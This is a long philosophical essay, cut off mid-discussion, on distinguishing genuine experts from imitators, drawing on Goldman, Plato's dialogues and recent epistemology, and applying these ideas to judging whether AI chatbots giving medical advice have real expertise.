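# Telling genuine expertise from imitation, and testing AI systems for it

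## What separates an expert from a convincing imitator?

An expert can answer questions or do tasks in some domain correctly and reliably, including in new cases, and much better than most people can. An imitator shows the signs by which people recognise an expert, such as the vocabulary and the assured manner, without the ability that normally goes with them. Telling the two apart is an old problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can distinguish a real doctor from a man who pretends to be one. The problem is also current, because AI systems now give fluent advice on almost any subject. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) lists summarising patient consultations and assessing job applications among the tasks for which many people now grant such systems authority.

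The person who has to tell an expert from an imitator usually lacks the expertise in question. Suppose a patient with a headache consults a doctor, a quack and a chatbot that gives medical advice. All three correctly call it a tension headache and recommend rest. The next patient has the same complaint, but she hit her head two days ago and takes a blood thinner. The doctor asks about falls and medicines and sends her to hospital, because she may be bleeding inside her skull. The quack recommends rest again. The chatbot might do either, and its good answer to the first patient is weak evidence of which it will do.

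### Being an expert and passing for one

Much of the philosophical debate starts from Alvin Goldman's definition in *Experts* (2001), which ties expertise to truth. An expert has more true beliefs about a domain, and fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Goldman added that the expert must also have a substantial body of true beliefs, because someone who makes slightly fewer errors about medicine than a badly misinformed population is still not a medical expert. He admitted that this threshold is vague. The expert must also have the skill to use this knowledge to reach true answers to new questions.

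The clause about false beliefs has a problem. Croce (2019), in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, imagines a herbalist who suspends judgement about everything in experimental medicine. She has no false beliefs about a new cancer treatment, so she has fewer than the oncologists testing it, but nobody should consult her about it. Goldman (2016), in *Expertise*, allowed that a high ratio of true to false beliefs might be the better requirement.

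A more serious problem with counting true beliefs is that someone can memorise them without understanding the subject. Croce's other example is Denny, a ski instructor who memorises all 10,000 questions and answers for a physiology licensing exam so that his brother can cheat. Denny now holds more true beliefs about physiology than almost anyone, so Croce concludes that expertise requires understanding how the parts of a subject relate to each other. The example may not require that conclusion, because Goldman's clause about new questions already excludes Denny, who couldn't answer a question he hadn't memorised.

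*Experts*, by Grundmann, describes a harder case. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but he can give reliable answers even to new questions because his friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician, answers anything he asks at once. Grundmann still denies that Max is an expert, because Max cannot reason from mathematical evidence himself. He defines an expert as someone who has more evidence than most people, reasons from it better than they do, and gets results that are good enough by an absolute standard. He does not require understanding, because Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician, saw correct solutions without having proofs of them. *What Do Experts Know?* (Fileva, 2022) does require understanding, but it also holds that experts must be able to work from the evidence themselves, as a pathologist must be able to examine the tissue.

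For someone who only wants the answer, Max is as good as Andrew as long as Max can reach Andrew by phone. The dispute matters because how someone gets their answers determines in which cases those answers will be wrong. A chatbot that looks up a guideline and repeats it is in much the same position as Max.

None of this depends on what other people think of the expert. Goldman calls anyone widely believed to be an expert a reputational expert, whether or not the belief is true, so a quack with many trusting patients counts as one. Philosophy of Brains' *Expertise and Society* gives the opposite example of Cassandra, who was right though nobody trusted her. Credentials are a formal kind of reputation, and Fileva points out that people sometimes get them through bribes and nepotism. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026), however, follows the sociologists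 Harry Collins and Robert Evans in treating recognition as part of becoming an expert, and denies that solving problems makes an AI system one. That is a fair account of how societies decide whom to call an expert, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know whether someone deserves the title.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) distinguishes an expert, who must pass an absolute threshold, from an epistemic authority, who only needs to be better placed to know than the person asking. Croce describes a young woman in a faith healer's closed community who has read one introductory medical textbook. She counts as an expert there under the philosopher David Coady's purely comparative definition, but not under Goldman's, which sets a threshold. It seems better to call her an authority for her neighbours. The same description may fit a chatbot, which could be worth listening to about a headache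 for someone who knows no medicine, even though it falls short of a doctor's expertise.

Two rival definitions start from the function of experts. Goldman's later proposal defines an expert as someone with the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, solve problems they could not solve alone. An imitator is then an adviser whose clients feel helped but are no closer to the right answer. Croce finds this definition both too broad and too narrow. It would include a grandmother who helps her grandson by roughly explaining how fish breathe, though she is no zoologist, and exclude a chemist who makes discoveries but cannot explain them to anyone, though the chemist is surely an expert. He instead defines experts by their capacity to advance their field by giving true answers to its open questions. Repeating what the field already knows, however accurately, would then count as imitation,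 so a strict reading would class many family doctors as imitators. Grundmann adds that a wine expert need not advance any science, and that mathematicians have contributed a great deal to biology without being biologists. The truth-linked definition handles these cases better, provided that expertise is judged mainly by answers to new questions.

### Four kinds of imitator

A convincing imitator can fall short of expertise in at least four ways, and a check that exposes one kind of imitator may miss another.

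A quack who knows that his pills are chalk is a fraud. He makes his living by displaying the signs of expertise, and he may become very good at it. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, and Grundmann thinks a quack might outperform a competent expert in front of a lay audience. But a fraud has something to hide, which gives an assessor (whoever is judging the claim) somewhere to start. He avoids tests he expects to fail, and a call to the university may reveal that his diploma is fake.

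Other quacks believe in their pills, so looking for signs of lying won't expose them. A thriving school of followers also proves little. Grundmann observes that phrenologists, who read character from the shape of the skull, successfully taught their doctrine to pupils who applied it to new heads and taught it in turn. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, report that dismissive views of scientists were overwhelmingly common among people who lacked basic knowledge of scientific method, and that people who had this knowledge were more trusting. Perhaps someone who does not know the standard cannot easily see that he falls below it. The remaining test is to compare the healer's results with what would have happened without him.

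A system can also give right answers by a method that fails on new cases, without anyone intending to deceive. Denny with his memorised exam is a human example. Plato would have called this a knack, a routine that gets results without any understanding of why, as opposed to a craft. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a clear case in software. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Applying the rule takes the same steps either way, so a good part of the success must have come from guessing likely English. Newer models that reason step by step do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy. An assessor can catch this kind of imitator only with cases that differ in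 a way the shortcut doesn't account for, as the second headache differs from the first.

Some imitators are real experts in another field. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested this and found no such effects. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as his leading example of an expert who passes judgement outside his field. He finds the same fault in the craftsmen of Plato's *Apology*, who thought their skill at their trades made them wise about everything else. Because these experts' credentials and past successes are genuine, the imitation is hard to spot, sometimes even for them. Fileva's example is the epidemiologists who recommended lockdowns in 2020. They were experts on the spread of a virus, but whether a lockdown was worth it also depended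 on its economic and psychiatric effects, and on how to weigh one harm against another. Ballantyne thinks such mixed questions are common enough that ordinary careful researchers trespass without noticing. A chatbot has no stated specialty to mark where its competence ends, and it may discuss a rare drug interaction in the same even tone as a cold.

### What one answer can prove

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues apply the distinction to language models. A child may fail a test of whether she can follow another person's mistaken belief because she did not understand the wording of the question. A model not trained to answer questions may likewise fail to reply in the required format while still assigning the right answer a higher probability than the wrong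 one. A model can also pass because the test and its answers were in its training data. An assessor can therefore err by reading a human ability into a fluent reply, or by dismissing a real ability because the machine did not reach the answer as a human would.

A single correct answer proves little, as an invented example shows. Nine headaches in ten are harmless, so the quack, who calls every headache harmless, is right 90% of the time. The doctor is right 98% of the time. A patient who thinks she is equally likely to be facing either one, and who then sees one correct answer, should raise her probability for the doctor from 50% to about 52% (0.98 divided by the sum of 0.98 and 0.90). Twenty correct answers in a row, on the ordinary mix of patients, would raise it to about 85%. One wrong answer would instead lower it from 50% to about 17%, but not to zero, since doctors make mistakes too.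 The choice of cases can matter far more than their number, because one correct diagnosis of a dangerous headache is enough to identify the doctor, since this quack never makes one.

### How a language model comes to sound like a doctor

A medical chatbot runs on a language model, which developers train in stages. They first train it to predict the next piece of text in a collection that often contains trillions of words and word fragments, adjusting its internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. This training raises the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ) over all positions i, where uᵢ is the piece of text at position i, k is how many pieces back the model can look, and Θ stands for the adjustable numbers. Next, the developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and then they train it with rewards for its answers. In a common method,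 people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace human approval and reward only correct solutions or working code.

Training a model to predict text or to earn reward could give it a doctor's manner with or without a doctor's ability. A model can predict the next line of a case report by tracking how the disease develops or by learning which phrases tend to follow which. A model trained on medical text should at least acquire the profession's way of talking, which sociologists call interactional expertise in a person who has it but can't do the work. When people rate the model's answers, they reward right diagnoses if they can tell them from wrong ones, and otherwise reward whatever sounds right. Automatic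 checkers solve much of this problem, but they are far more available for arithmetic and code than for medical diagnosis.

If a system's answers to new questions are reliably right, it meets the truth-linked definition of expertise, whatever its inner workings lack. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models have no internal place to test or withdraw claims, so plausible wording replaces evaluation even when the answers are accurate. Some writers think this settles the case against machine expertise, but that conclusion seems too quick.

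There is also evidence that a model trained only to predict can learn more than how to talk about a subject. Van Duijn and colleagues recount the case of Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They never gave it the board or the rules. Yet they could read the full position from its internal activity, and when they altered that internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered one. Othello is much simpler than medicine, so the experiment shows only that prediction can produce this kind of internal representation. A fluent answer about headaches doesn't show whether a particular system has one for headaches.

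### Why discretion raises the stakes

Discretion is the authority to decide particular cases on one's own judgement, without a fixed rule or prior approval. A doctor uses it when she decides which patients to send for a scan. A chatbot has considerable discretion if it orders the scan or changes a dose by itself, but none if it only drafts a recommendation for her to sign, however good the draft is.

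Misjudging someone's expertise does more harm when that person has discretion, partly because nobody is there to catch a mistake before it affects the patient. Institutions also tend to grant discretion in unusual cases that no protocol covers, which are the cases where an imitator with a good shortcut fails. A quack who has to follow a checklist for head injuries will send the second patient to hospital, as anyone else would. If the decision is left to him, he will send her home to rest. A chatbot with the same flaw would send home every such patient who consulted it.

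Discretion usually also involves weighing one outcome against another, such as how much risk of bleeding to accept to prevent a stroke. Fileva's point about the epidemiologists applies here too, since knowing the odds does not make anyone an expert on what a patient should value. But withholding discretion from a competent adviser delays every case that needs a second signature, and a patient with a bleed inside the skull may not have time to wait.

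## Can someone without an expertise recognise it in others?

Many people without medical training choose good doctors, but it is less clear whether they can have good reasons for their choice. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues that only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Much of the later debate is about where that argument goes wrong and how much of it is right.

### The argument of the *Charmides*

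The dialogue is about temperance, a Greek virtue close to self-control and self-knowledge. Critias, an Athenian aristocrat, defines it as a "knowledge of knowledge", which has no subject except knowledge itself and the lack of it. He expects a great deal from it. Rulers who had it would know who knew what, so they could hand each task to someone competent and keep everyone else away from it. Socrates grants that such knowledge may exist and asks whether it would let anyone do this. With medicine as the example, his argument runs as follows:

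1. Medicine is the knowledge of health and disease, and this subject is what makes it medicine and not some other kind of knowledge.
2. To test whether someone knows medicine, one must therefore examine him on health and disease, by asking whether what he says about them is true and what he does about them is right.
3. Nobody can judge either of these without knowing medicine.
4. A person who has only knowledge of knowledge does not know medicine.
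5. So that person cannot tell a doctor from someone who pretends to be one, or who wrongly believes he is one. Only another doctor can.

Critias's temperate ruler could at most tell that a person knows something, not what they know. Tsouna (2022), in *The Argument from Benefit (169c3–175a8)*, points out that this is a problem for Critias himself. Early in the dialogue, Critias presents Socrates as a doctor to young Charmides, who has been suffering from headaches. Critias thinks he is playing a trick, but if the argument is right, he could not have known whether Socrates was a doctor.

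Premise 2 is the doubtful one, because it assumes that all evidence about a doctor is medical evidence. Goldman notes that a juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good his eyesight is. A patient can likewise ask where a doctor trained and what other doctors think of her, without judging any medicine. Premise 3 has exceptions too, since a patient can sometimes see for herself that a doctor's prediction came true. Tsouna defends the argument by saying that Socrates and Critias want reliable judgements that come from expertise, not the opinions everyone has about doctors. That seems right as a reading of Plato. The argument then works against Critias's idea of rulers who never make a mistake, but leaves open whether a patient can do better than chance at recognising a good doctor.

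### What cross-examination can expose

The argument is also a problem for Socrates himself. In other dialogues he cross-examines people who claim to know what courage or piety is and concludes that they don't, while insisting that he doesn't know either. If only an expert can test an expert, he has no right to that conclusion. Gentzler discusses this problem in a 1995 paper that Goldman cites, and Tsouna also raises it.

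A non-expert can still test whether a person's statements agree with each other, as Socrates mostly does, because this takes little knowledge of the subject. Suppose a quack says that every headache is harmless. A patient asks him whether a blow to the head can cause bleeding inside the skull, whether such bleeding can cause a headache, and whether the bleeding is dangerous. If he says yes to all three, he has contradicted himself, and she has shown it using only what he told her. But a quack who denied that blows to the head can cause such bleeding would have stayed consistent and passed the test.

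Cross-examination can therefore expose some imitators, but it can't confirm that someone is an expert. A contradiction proves that at least one of the person's statements is false, without showing which, and a thorough phrenologist may never contradict himself. The method can also be unfair to real experts, since a good doctor who rarely has to state general rules may say something too sweeping and then have to take it back. Lane (2024), in a lecture on experts and politics, presents Socratic questioning as a way for non-experts to discover that many self-proclaimed experts are not experts. She adds that it can reveal biases, such as motivated reasoning, in people who do have some expertise. Henry (2023) goes further in *Socrates the Expert*, arguing that Socrates is an expert in recognising experts and that readers can reconstruct his procedure from the dialogues. This expertise sounds rather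 close to the skill that Socrates refused to grant Critias.

Plato also describes tests that don't require knowledge of the subject. In the *Laches*, two fathers want advice on educating their sons, and Socrates asks the advisers who their teachers were. An adviser who had no teacher should at least be able to point to people he has made better. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates applies the same test to anyone who wants public work. A man who offers to build the city's walls should be able to say who taught him and show private buildings he has built. A man who wants to be a public doctor should be able to name someone he has cured.

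A teacher's name helps a novice only if she already has some reason to trust the teacher, so she faces the same problem in judging the teacher. With a finished building, she can at least see for herself whether it is still standing.

Grundmann credits Scott LaBarge, who wrote *Socrates and the Recognition of Experts* (1997), with another test, which is that an expert should be able to teach what he knows. But phrenologists had no trouble training pupils, and Grundmann uses this to pose a dilemma. If successful teaching means that pupils gain knowledge, a novice can't tell whether it has happened. If it only means that they become confident and able to apply the doctrine, a novice can tell, but phrenologists pass the test too.

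### Is trust in experts blind?

According to Goldman, the philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, even though people can gain knowledge this way. A layperson usually lacks the expert's reasons, can't judge how well they support the conclusion, and doesn't know the objections to them. So she seems to have no rational ground for her trust, even when she happens to trust the right person.

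Other philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, think that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have some reason not to. This doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, because nobody can reasonably believe both. Goldman thinks the listener has to decide between them using evidence about the speakers. For example, a man in a parked car with his eyes shut may believe someone who describes the passing traffic to him, but he should stop if he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

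Goldman replies to Hardwig that a novice can lack the expert's reasons for a claim and still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. A patient may not know why a blood thinner makes a head injury more dangerous, but still have good evidence that her doctor knows. Goldman applies this to a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree. She cannot become an expert before she has to decide, and she does not trust her own opinions on the subject. He asks only whether she can be justified in giving one expert more credence than the other, not whether she can settle their dispute.

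A novice can check some of what experts say. Goldman calls a statement esoteric for her if it belongs to the experts' field and she can't find out whether it is true. Statements outside the field, which she may be able to check, are exoteric. For example, a patient knows whether she takes a blood thinner, so a statement about that is exoteric for her, while a statement about how much risk the drug adds is esoteric. She may fully understand an esoteric statement and still be unable to assess it. Much of an expert's argument consists of such statements, so listening to it is rarely enough for her to judge the speaker's expertise.

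Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that she might use instead, and doesn't claim that the list is complete:

- the arguments that the two experts exchange
- the agreement of other experts with one or the other
- appraisals by people qualified to judge them, including credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

An imitator can fake every one of these, though some cost him much more effort than others.

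### Arguments, interests and credentials

A novice who watches a debate can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater knowledge, even if she can't tell whether the answers are true. He puts less weight on speed and smoothness, which can be coached. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks unanswered objections are a poor guide too. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating. An imitator's answers can be false as long as the audience can't tell. "Every time" is probably too strong, because a real expert may raise something the imitator has never heard of, and even a lay audience can sometimes notice when the imitator changes the subject. Grundmann doubts that novices could fix the test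 by counting only good objections and correct answers, because he thinks they would need to be experts already to identify them.

Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. If one of two experts gains from a particular answer and the other does not, the second deserves more trust, other things being equal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% had unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap may be innocent, if companies mostly paid for studies of drugs that they had good reason to think would do well. But a novice who knows only who paid for each report still has a reason to be more careful with those the companies sponsored.

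An imitator can hide their funding or make it look ordinary. Levy recounts that the tobacco industry paid for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, partly to cultivate friendly experts. He thinks it takes expertise to see why this funding corrupted research when government grants do not. Imitators can also accuse real experts of being biased by money, since many scientists depend on grants for some or all of their salary. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because then the experts who might have exposed it have it too. Grundmann notes that finding no bias in someone doesn't show that they are an expert.

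Credentials record the opinion of people qualified to judge. A medical school gives degrees to students who have shown that they know what its examiners think a doctor must know, so Goldman treats a degree as a kind of agreement by other experts. Forging a diploma is the crude way to fake credentials. Imitators are harder to detect when they recruit someone with real credentials or set up an institute that awards its own prizes. Levy gives examples of both from industry campaigns to create doubt about science. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of these campaigns.

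Real credentials also don't guarantee that any particular answer is right. Peter Duesberg was a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS, and Grundmann uses him to show that someone with past expertise can hold a crackpot theory. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) distinguishes being an expert from having authority on a particular question, which depends on whether the expert's belief about that question is well founded. A patient who reads a doctor's certificates learns something about the doctor's expertise, but much less about the doctor's authority on a particular question.

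### How much does agreement add?

If most experts side with one of the two, it seems natural to follow them. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this is a mistake. Let H be the claim in dispute, and X(H) the fact that expert X believes it. A novice who learns X's opinion should multiply her odds on H by

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H),

which is how likely X is to believe the claim if it is true, divided by how likely he is to believe it if it is false. If she then learns that a second expert, Y, agrees with X, she should multiply her odds again by

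P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H).

This second ratio compares how likely Y is to agree with X when X is right and when X is wrong.

Suppose a patient thinks her headache is as likely to be dangerous as harmless, so her odds that it is dangerous are 1. One doctor says it is dangerous, and he is four times as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false. Her odds rise to 4, a probability of 80%. If a second, equally good doctor examines her without knowing what the first one said and reaches the same conclusion, the odds rise to 16, or about 94%. But if the second doctor merely repeats whatever the first one says, he is certain to agree whether the first is right or wrong, so the odds stay at 4.

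The second doctor can add nothing even if he sometimes disagrees with the first. If he agrees 80% of the time, whether the first doctor is right or wrong, the ratio is still 1. He adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the first doctor is right. If he agrees 90% of the time in those cases and 60% of the time when the first doctor is wrong, the ratio is 1.5, and the odds rise from 4 to 6. A perfect echo adds nothing, however reliable it is. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and so are exactly as reliable as he is.

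A second expert can be independent enough without having worked alone. He might have done his own experiment, or listened to the first expert's reasons and looked for objections the first had missed. The novice only needs some reason to think he would have disagreed if he had found a good objection, even if she couldn't have followed it herself. Goldman thinks she can often assume this of scientists, who tend to criticise each other's work.

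The philosopher John Pollock suggested a more generous rule, that a novice may assume experts are independent until she has evidence otherwise. Goldman rejects it because people in the same field have very often learned from the same person or group. Several language models with much the same training data may not be independent either.

When opinion is divided, counting heads can even favour the less likely answer. Suppose ten advisers tell the patient that her headache is harmless, but nine of them are repeating the tenth. Two doctors who examined her separately say it is dangerous. If the tenth adviser and the two doctors are equally good, his opinion divides the odds of danger by 4 and theirs together multiply them by 16. If the odds were even at first, they are now 4 to 1 that the headache is dangerous. Similarly, Goldman would not tell a novice to follow creationists even if they outnumbered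 evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

An imitator can easily produce agreement of this kind, since he needs only followers or a claim that many outlets will repeat. To convince someone who understands the argument, he also has to hide the links between the people who agree with him, and journalists or rivals may uncover those links.

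### Records that anyone can check

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. But to find out how often an expert has been right, the novice seems to need the right answers, which she doesn't have.

His solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether this was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer makes many such statements long before other people can check them, and they keep turning out to be true, even people who know no astronomy can conclude that she must have some way of knowing that they lack.

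Repairs work the same way. The owner of a broken air conditioner doesn't know what is wrong with it, but she can see whether the engineer's remedy gets it running. Goldman adds that the system should recover faster than it would untreated, which matters in medicine because many complaints pass by themselves. Luck is also a much poorer explanation for success when a doctor has picked the right medicine out of tens of thousands than when there were only two answers to choose from.

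A swindler can fake a record of correct predictions when a question has only two possible answers. He writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall. He then writes only to those who received the correct prediction, and splits them in the same way. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row. She can't know that his record is worthless unless she sees the letters he sent to other people. A quack can do something similar with less effort by treating only minor complaints and talking about the patients who recovered. Such tricks are much harder when somebody else chooses the cases and records every answer before the results come in.

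Many experts have no record that a novice could use. Goldman admits that a juror can't research the past testimony of the two expert witnesses in front of her. Grundmann adds that history, mathematics and philosophy mostly don't make predictions, and that scientists confirm many of their predictions in laboratories, with results that laypeople could not interpret. Even a visible success may show less than it seems to. Levy points out that if a car stops well after a mechanic replaces its brake pads, the owner has evidence that the mechanic can replace brake pads, but hardly any that the old ones needed replacing.

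But a few people's good track records can support trust in many others who have none. If astronomers who have predicted eclipses train others, their pupils have probably learned the same methods. If they vouch for a colleague, that is some evidence of the colleague's expertise. Goldman relies on this to stop the regress in which a novice trusts a doctor because of her teachers, and the teachers because of theirs. This reasoning is only as reliable as the training, since some experts teach badly or pass every student.

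### Does applying these tests already take expertise?

Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people use them, but he denies that novices can use them well in the disputes where they most need help, because that would take the expertise they lack. His argument is most convincing about agreement among experts. Agreement counts only as far as the experts are independent, but scientists constantly have to rely on each other. Co-authors often can't repeat each other's work, and a biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust. The healthy amount of reliance varies by field, and probably differs between computational linguistics and glaciology. So when climate contrarians dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink, a novice can't show from her own knowledge that they are wrong.

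Levy compares such a novice with Ballantyne's epistemic trespassers, experts who stray outside their field. Trespassers are usually unreliable, even though they are trained and know what good evidence looks like in their own field. A novice who decides for herself whether climatologists defer to each other too much is also trespassing, with less preparation. Ballantyne allows that an expert's skills sometimes transfer to a new field. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, reply that skills and evidence do not justify a trespasser unless he also has a refined sense of how and to whom he should defer, which a novice is unlikely to have.

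In Levy's view, people use these criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust the scientists it employs, just as someone who trusts a television channel will trust the contrarian it introduces as a professor. Both are paying attention to credentials, and doing so fairly sensibly. If the channel is a bad source, telling its viewers to pay more attention to credentials won't help, because they will look for credentials that such sources endorse.

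A good reply can start from Levy's concession that where a record is plain and easy to check, people have usually used it already, and the dispute does not last. The disputes that do last are therefore mostly the ones where the tests work badly. If the tests fail in arguments about climate policy, that is weak evidence that they will fail someone choosing between two mechanics.

Track records also let people start trusting an expert without relying on earlier trust. People who saw the eclipse arrive on time did not first have to trust a university. If they then trust the astronomer's pupils and colleagues, they are extending their trust, as Levy says everyone does, but from something they checked. Grundmann would have laypeople begin by treating members of the scientific community as experts in a minimal sense, because science selects trained people and makes them compete, and then follow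 the consensus among them. They should stop if they learn that the selection has broken down, as it did in Soviet biology under Lysenko. By itself, this approach looks like one more extension of trust. The case for it is stronger if science has also earned that trust through results that laypeople could see, although Grundmann thinks track records are of only marginal use to them.

Still, a disputed claim about public health is much harder for a novice to check than an eclipse prediction. Researchers still disagree about whether the recession of 2008 raised or lowered mortality, according to Levy, even though deaths are among the easier things to count. A novice who wonders whether lockdowns did more good than harm has no record to consult, because the experts can't agree on what the record is. Levy's objection seems to hold for questions like that.

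Novices can still have good reason to believe some claims. Levy (2026) argues in *Social Epistemic Warrant?* that a layperson may often dismiss an objection she can't answer, because she would have heard by now if it were a good one. She must be justified in believing that experts would have taken up a good objection, that they would have changed their minds if it succeeded, and that the news would have reached her. This reasoning works for the broad claims people act on, such as that human activity is warming the climate, but not for the details. Suppose someone claims in a video that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees, rather than 2.5 to 4. Experts might have accepted that correction without any newspaper reporting it.

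Whether the layperson's reasoning works depends on the experts and the news media, and she may be unable to check either. Levy admits that someone who uses the same reasoning to dismiss good objections to bad science may notice no difference. He would therefore put more effort into institutions than into advice for novices. He notes in his earlier paper that when buyers could no longer know their sellers personally, trade associations and stock exchanges took over some of the role of personal reputation, and he thinks expert advice urgently needs an equivalent. The people who ran it would have considerable power and would themselves need a reliable way to decide which experts to endorse.

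## Can Plato's method of division separate the expert from the imitator?

Goldman's five kinds of evidence are all signs that a person may be an expert. In Plato's *Gorgias*, *Sophist* and *Statesman*, the speakers instead compare an expert with the people who pass for one and try to say exactly how they differ.

### Medicine and cookery

In the *Gorgias*, a young admirer of the speech teacher Gorgias asks Socrates what craft he takes rhetoric to be. Socrates replies that it is a knack for giving pleasure, not a craft, and that it imitates justice as cookery imitates medicine. He thinks that if a cook and a doctor had to compete over who knew which foods are best for the body, and the jury were children, or adults with no more sense than children, the doctor would starve to death.

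Socrates gives two marks of a craft. First, its practitioner aims at the good of whatever he works on. A doctor aims at the patient's health, while a cook guesses at what the patient will enjoy. Second, the practitioner can give an account of what he does. A doctor understands the patient and the treatment and can say why one suits the other. Socrates refuses to call anything a craft without such an account, which is a strong demand that many skilled people might not meet.

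Cookery lacks both marks, but a practice can have one without the other. A food chemist may be able to explain why people keep eating his crisps but not care about anyone's health. An old midwife may want only the good of mother and child, and usually achieve it, without knowing why her methods work. An assessor who asks only for reasons would pass the chemist and fail the midwife.

Socrates's full scheme has four crafts, each with its own imitation:

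| | Instils a good condition | Corrects a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Gymnastics (imitation: cosmetics) | Medicine (imitation: cookery) |
| Soul | Legislation (imitation: sophistry) | Justice (imitation: rhetoric) |

The column headings are modern. Socrates doesn't say what the crafts in each column have in common, so *The Puzzle of the Sophist* (Vlasits, 2021) adopts headings suggested by Jessica Moss. In this scheme, an imitation always copies a particular craft. A baker imitates a doctor when he recommends his cakes for digestion, but not when he sells them just as cakes.

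Later in the dialogue, Socrates seems to change his mind about rhetoric. Renaud, in *Dialectic as True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias*, points out that Socrates first calls it useless flattery and then speaks of a true rhetoric that improves the citizens. If both kinds exist, listeners may be unable to tell from a good speech which kind they are hearing.

### Defining an angler

The main speaker of the *Sophist* is an unnamed visitor from Elea, a Greek city in southern Italy. He wants to define the sophists. These were teachers who charged for lessons in argument and virtue, and many Athenians confused them with philosophers. He uses the method of division, which starts with a broad kind that contains the target, splits it, keeps the part that contains the target, and repeats this until only the target is left. The steps together make up the definition.

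The Visitor practises on the angler, because everybody agrees about what an angler does. He begins with expertise in general and makes nine cuts:

1. Some experts produce things, and others acquire things that already exist. Anglers acquire.
2. People acquire things by agreement, as in trade, or by capture. Anglers capture.
3. They capture openly, by fighting, or secretly, by hunting. Anglers hunt.
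4. They hunt lifeless things or animals. Anglers hunt animals.
5. The animals live on land or swim. Anglers hunt swimmers.
6. The swimmers are water birds or fish. Anglers hunt fish.
7. People catch fish by enclosing them, as with nets, or by striking them. Anglers strike.
8. They strike at night by firelight, or by day with barbed hooks. Anglers use hooks.
9. They spear the fish from above, or hook it by the mouth and draw it up from below. Anglers draw it up.

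The early cuts remove people nobody would confuse with anglers, such as potters and merchants. The late cuts are more useful because they separate anglers from people who have nearly everything in common with them, such as spear-fishermen.

### Six descriptions of a sophist

The Visitor then looks for the sophist, and finds him too often. The sophist shares the angler's path as far as hunting animals, but his prey lives on land, and he catches it by persuasion and for a fee. So he is a hired hunter of rich young men. By other routes he turns out to be:

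- a wholesaler of knowledge about virtue
- a retailer of such knowledge
- a merchant who sells knowledge he has made himself
- a debater who argues for money
- an educator who frees people from false beliefs by refuting them

The last description sounds much more like Socrates. The Visitor is uneasy about it and remarks that a wolf also looks like a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Method and Metaphysics in Plato’s Sophist and Statesman* (2005) treats it as a case of mistaken identity, in which the division has picked out something different that goes by the same name because of a superficial resemblance. Many Athenians also mistook Socrates for a sophist.

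Theaetetus, the young mathematician who answers the Visitor's questions, now says he is confused about what a sophist really is. Scholars disagree about why. On the traditional view of division, the two sides of a cut exclude each other, and every cut states part of a thing's essence. A craft that acquires things could not then also produce them, so the descriptions of the sophist that begin from acquisition would contradict the Visitor's final definition, which begins from production.

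Vlasits thinks the descriptions may all be true, contrary to the traditional view. The Visitor asks what single skill could lie behind so many activities, and never tries to find out which descriptions are false. Plato also lets kinds overlap elsewhere in the dialogue. Wage-earning appears first under exchange by agreement and later under hunting, a form of capture. Vlasits compares this to a pyramid scheme, whose victims hand over their money willingly because they don't know they are being hunted. On his reading, Theaetetus has several true descriptions of the sophist but still doesn't know what makes someone a sophist.

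This reading fits the text well, at least for the five descriptions that don't suggest Socrates. It also explains why lists of outward features do little to help a patient tell a quack from a doctor. Both charge fees, see people by appointment and speak confidently about headaches.

### Imitation with knowledge and without it

The Visitor finds the missing skill by asking how sophists can argue with anyone about anything. Nobody can know everything, yet their pupils believe that sophists do. He concludes that a sophist only appears to know the things he argues about. Similarly, a painter who shows small children his pictures from a distance can convince them that he can make whatever he likes.

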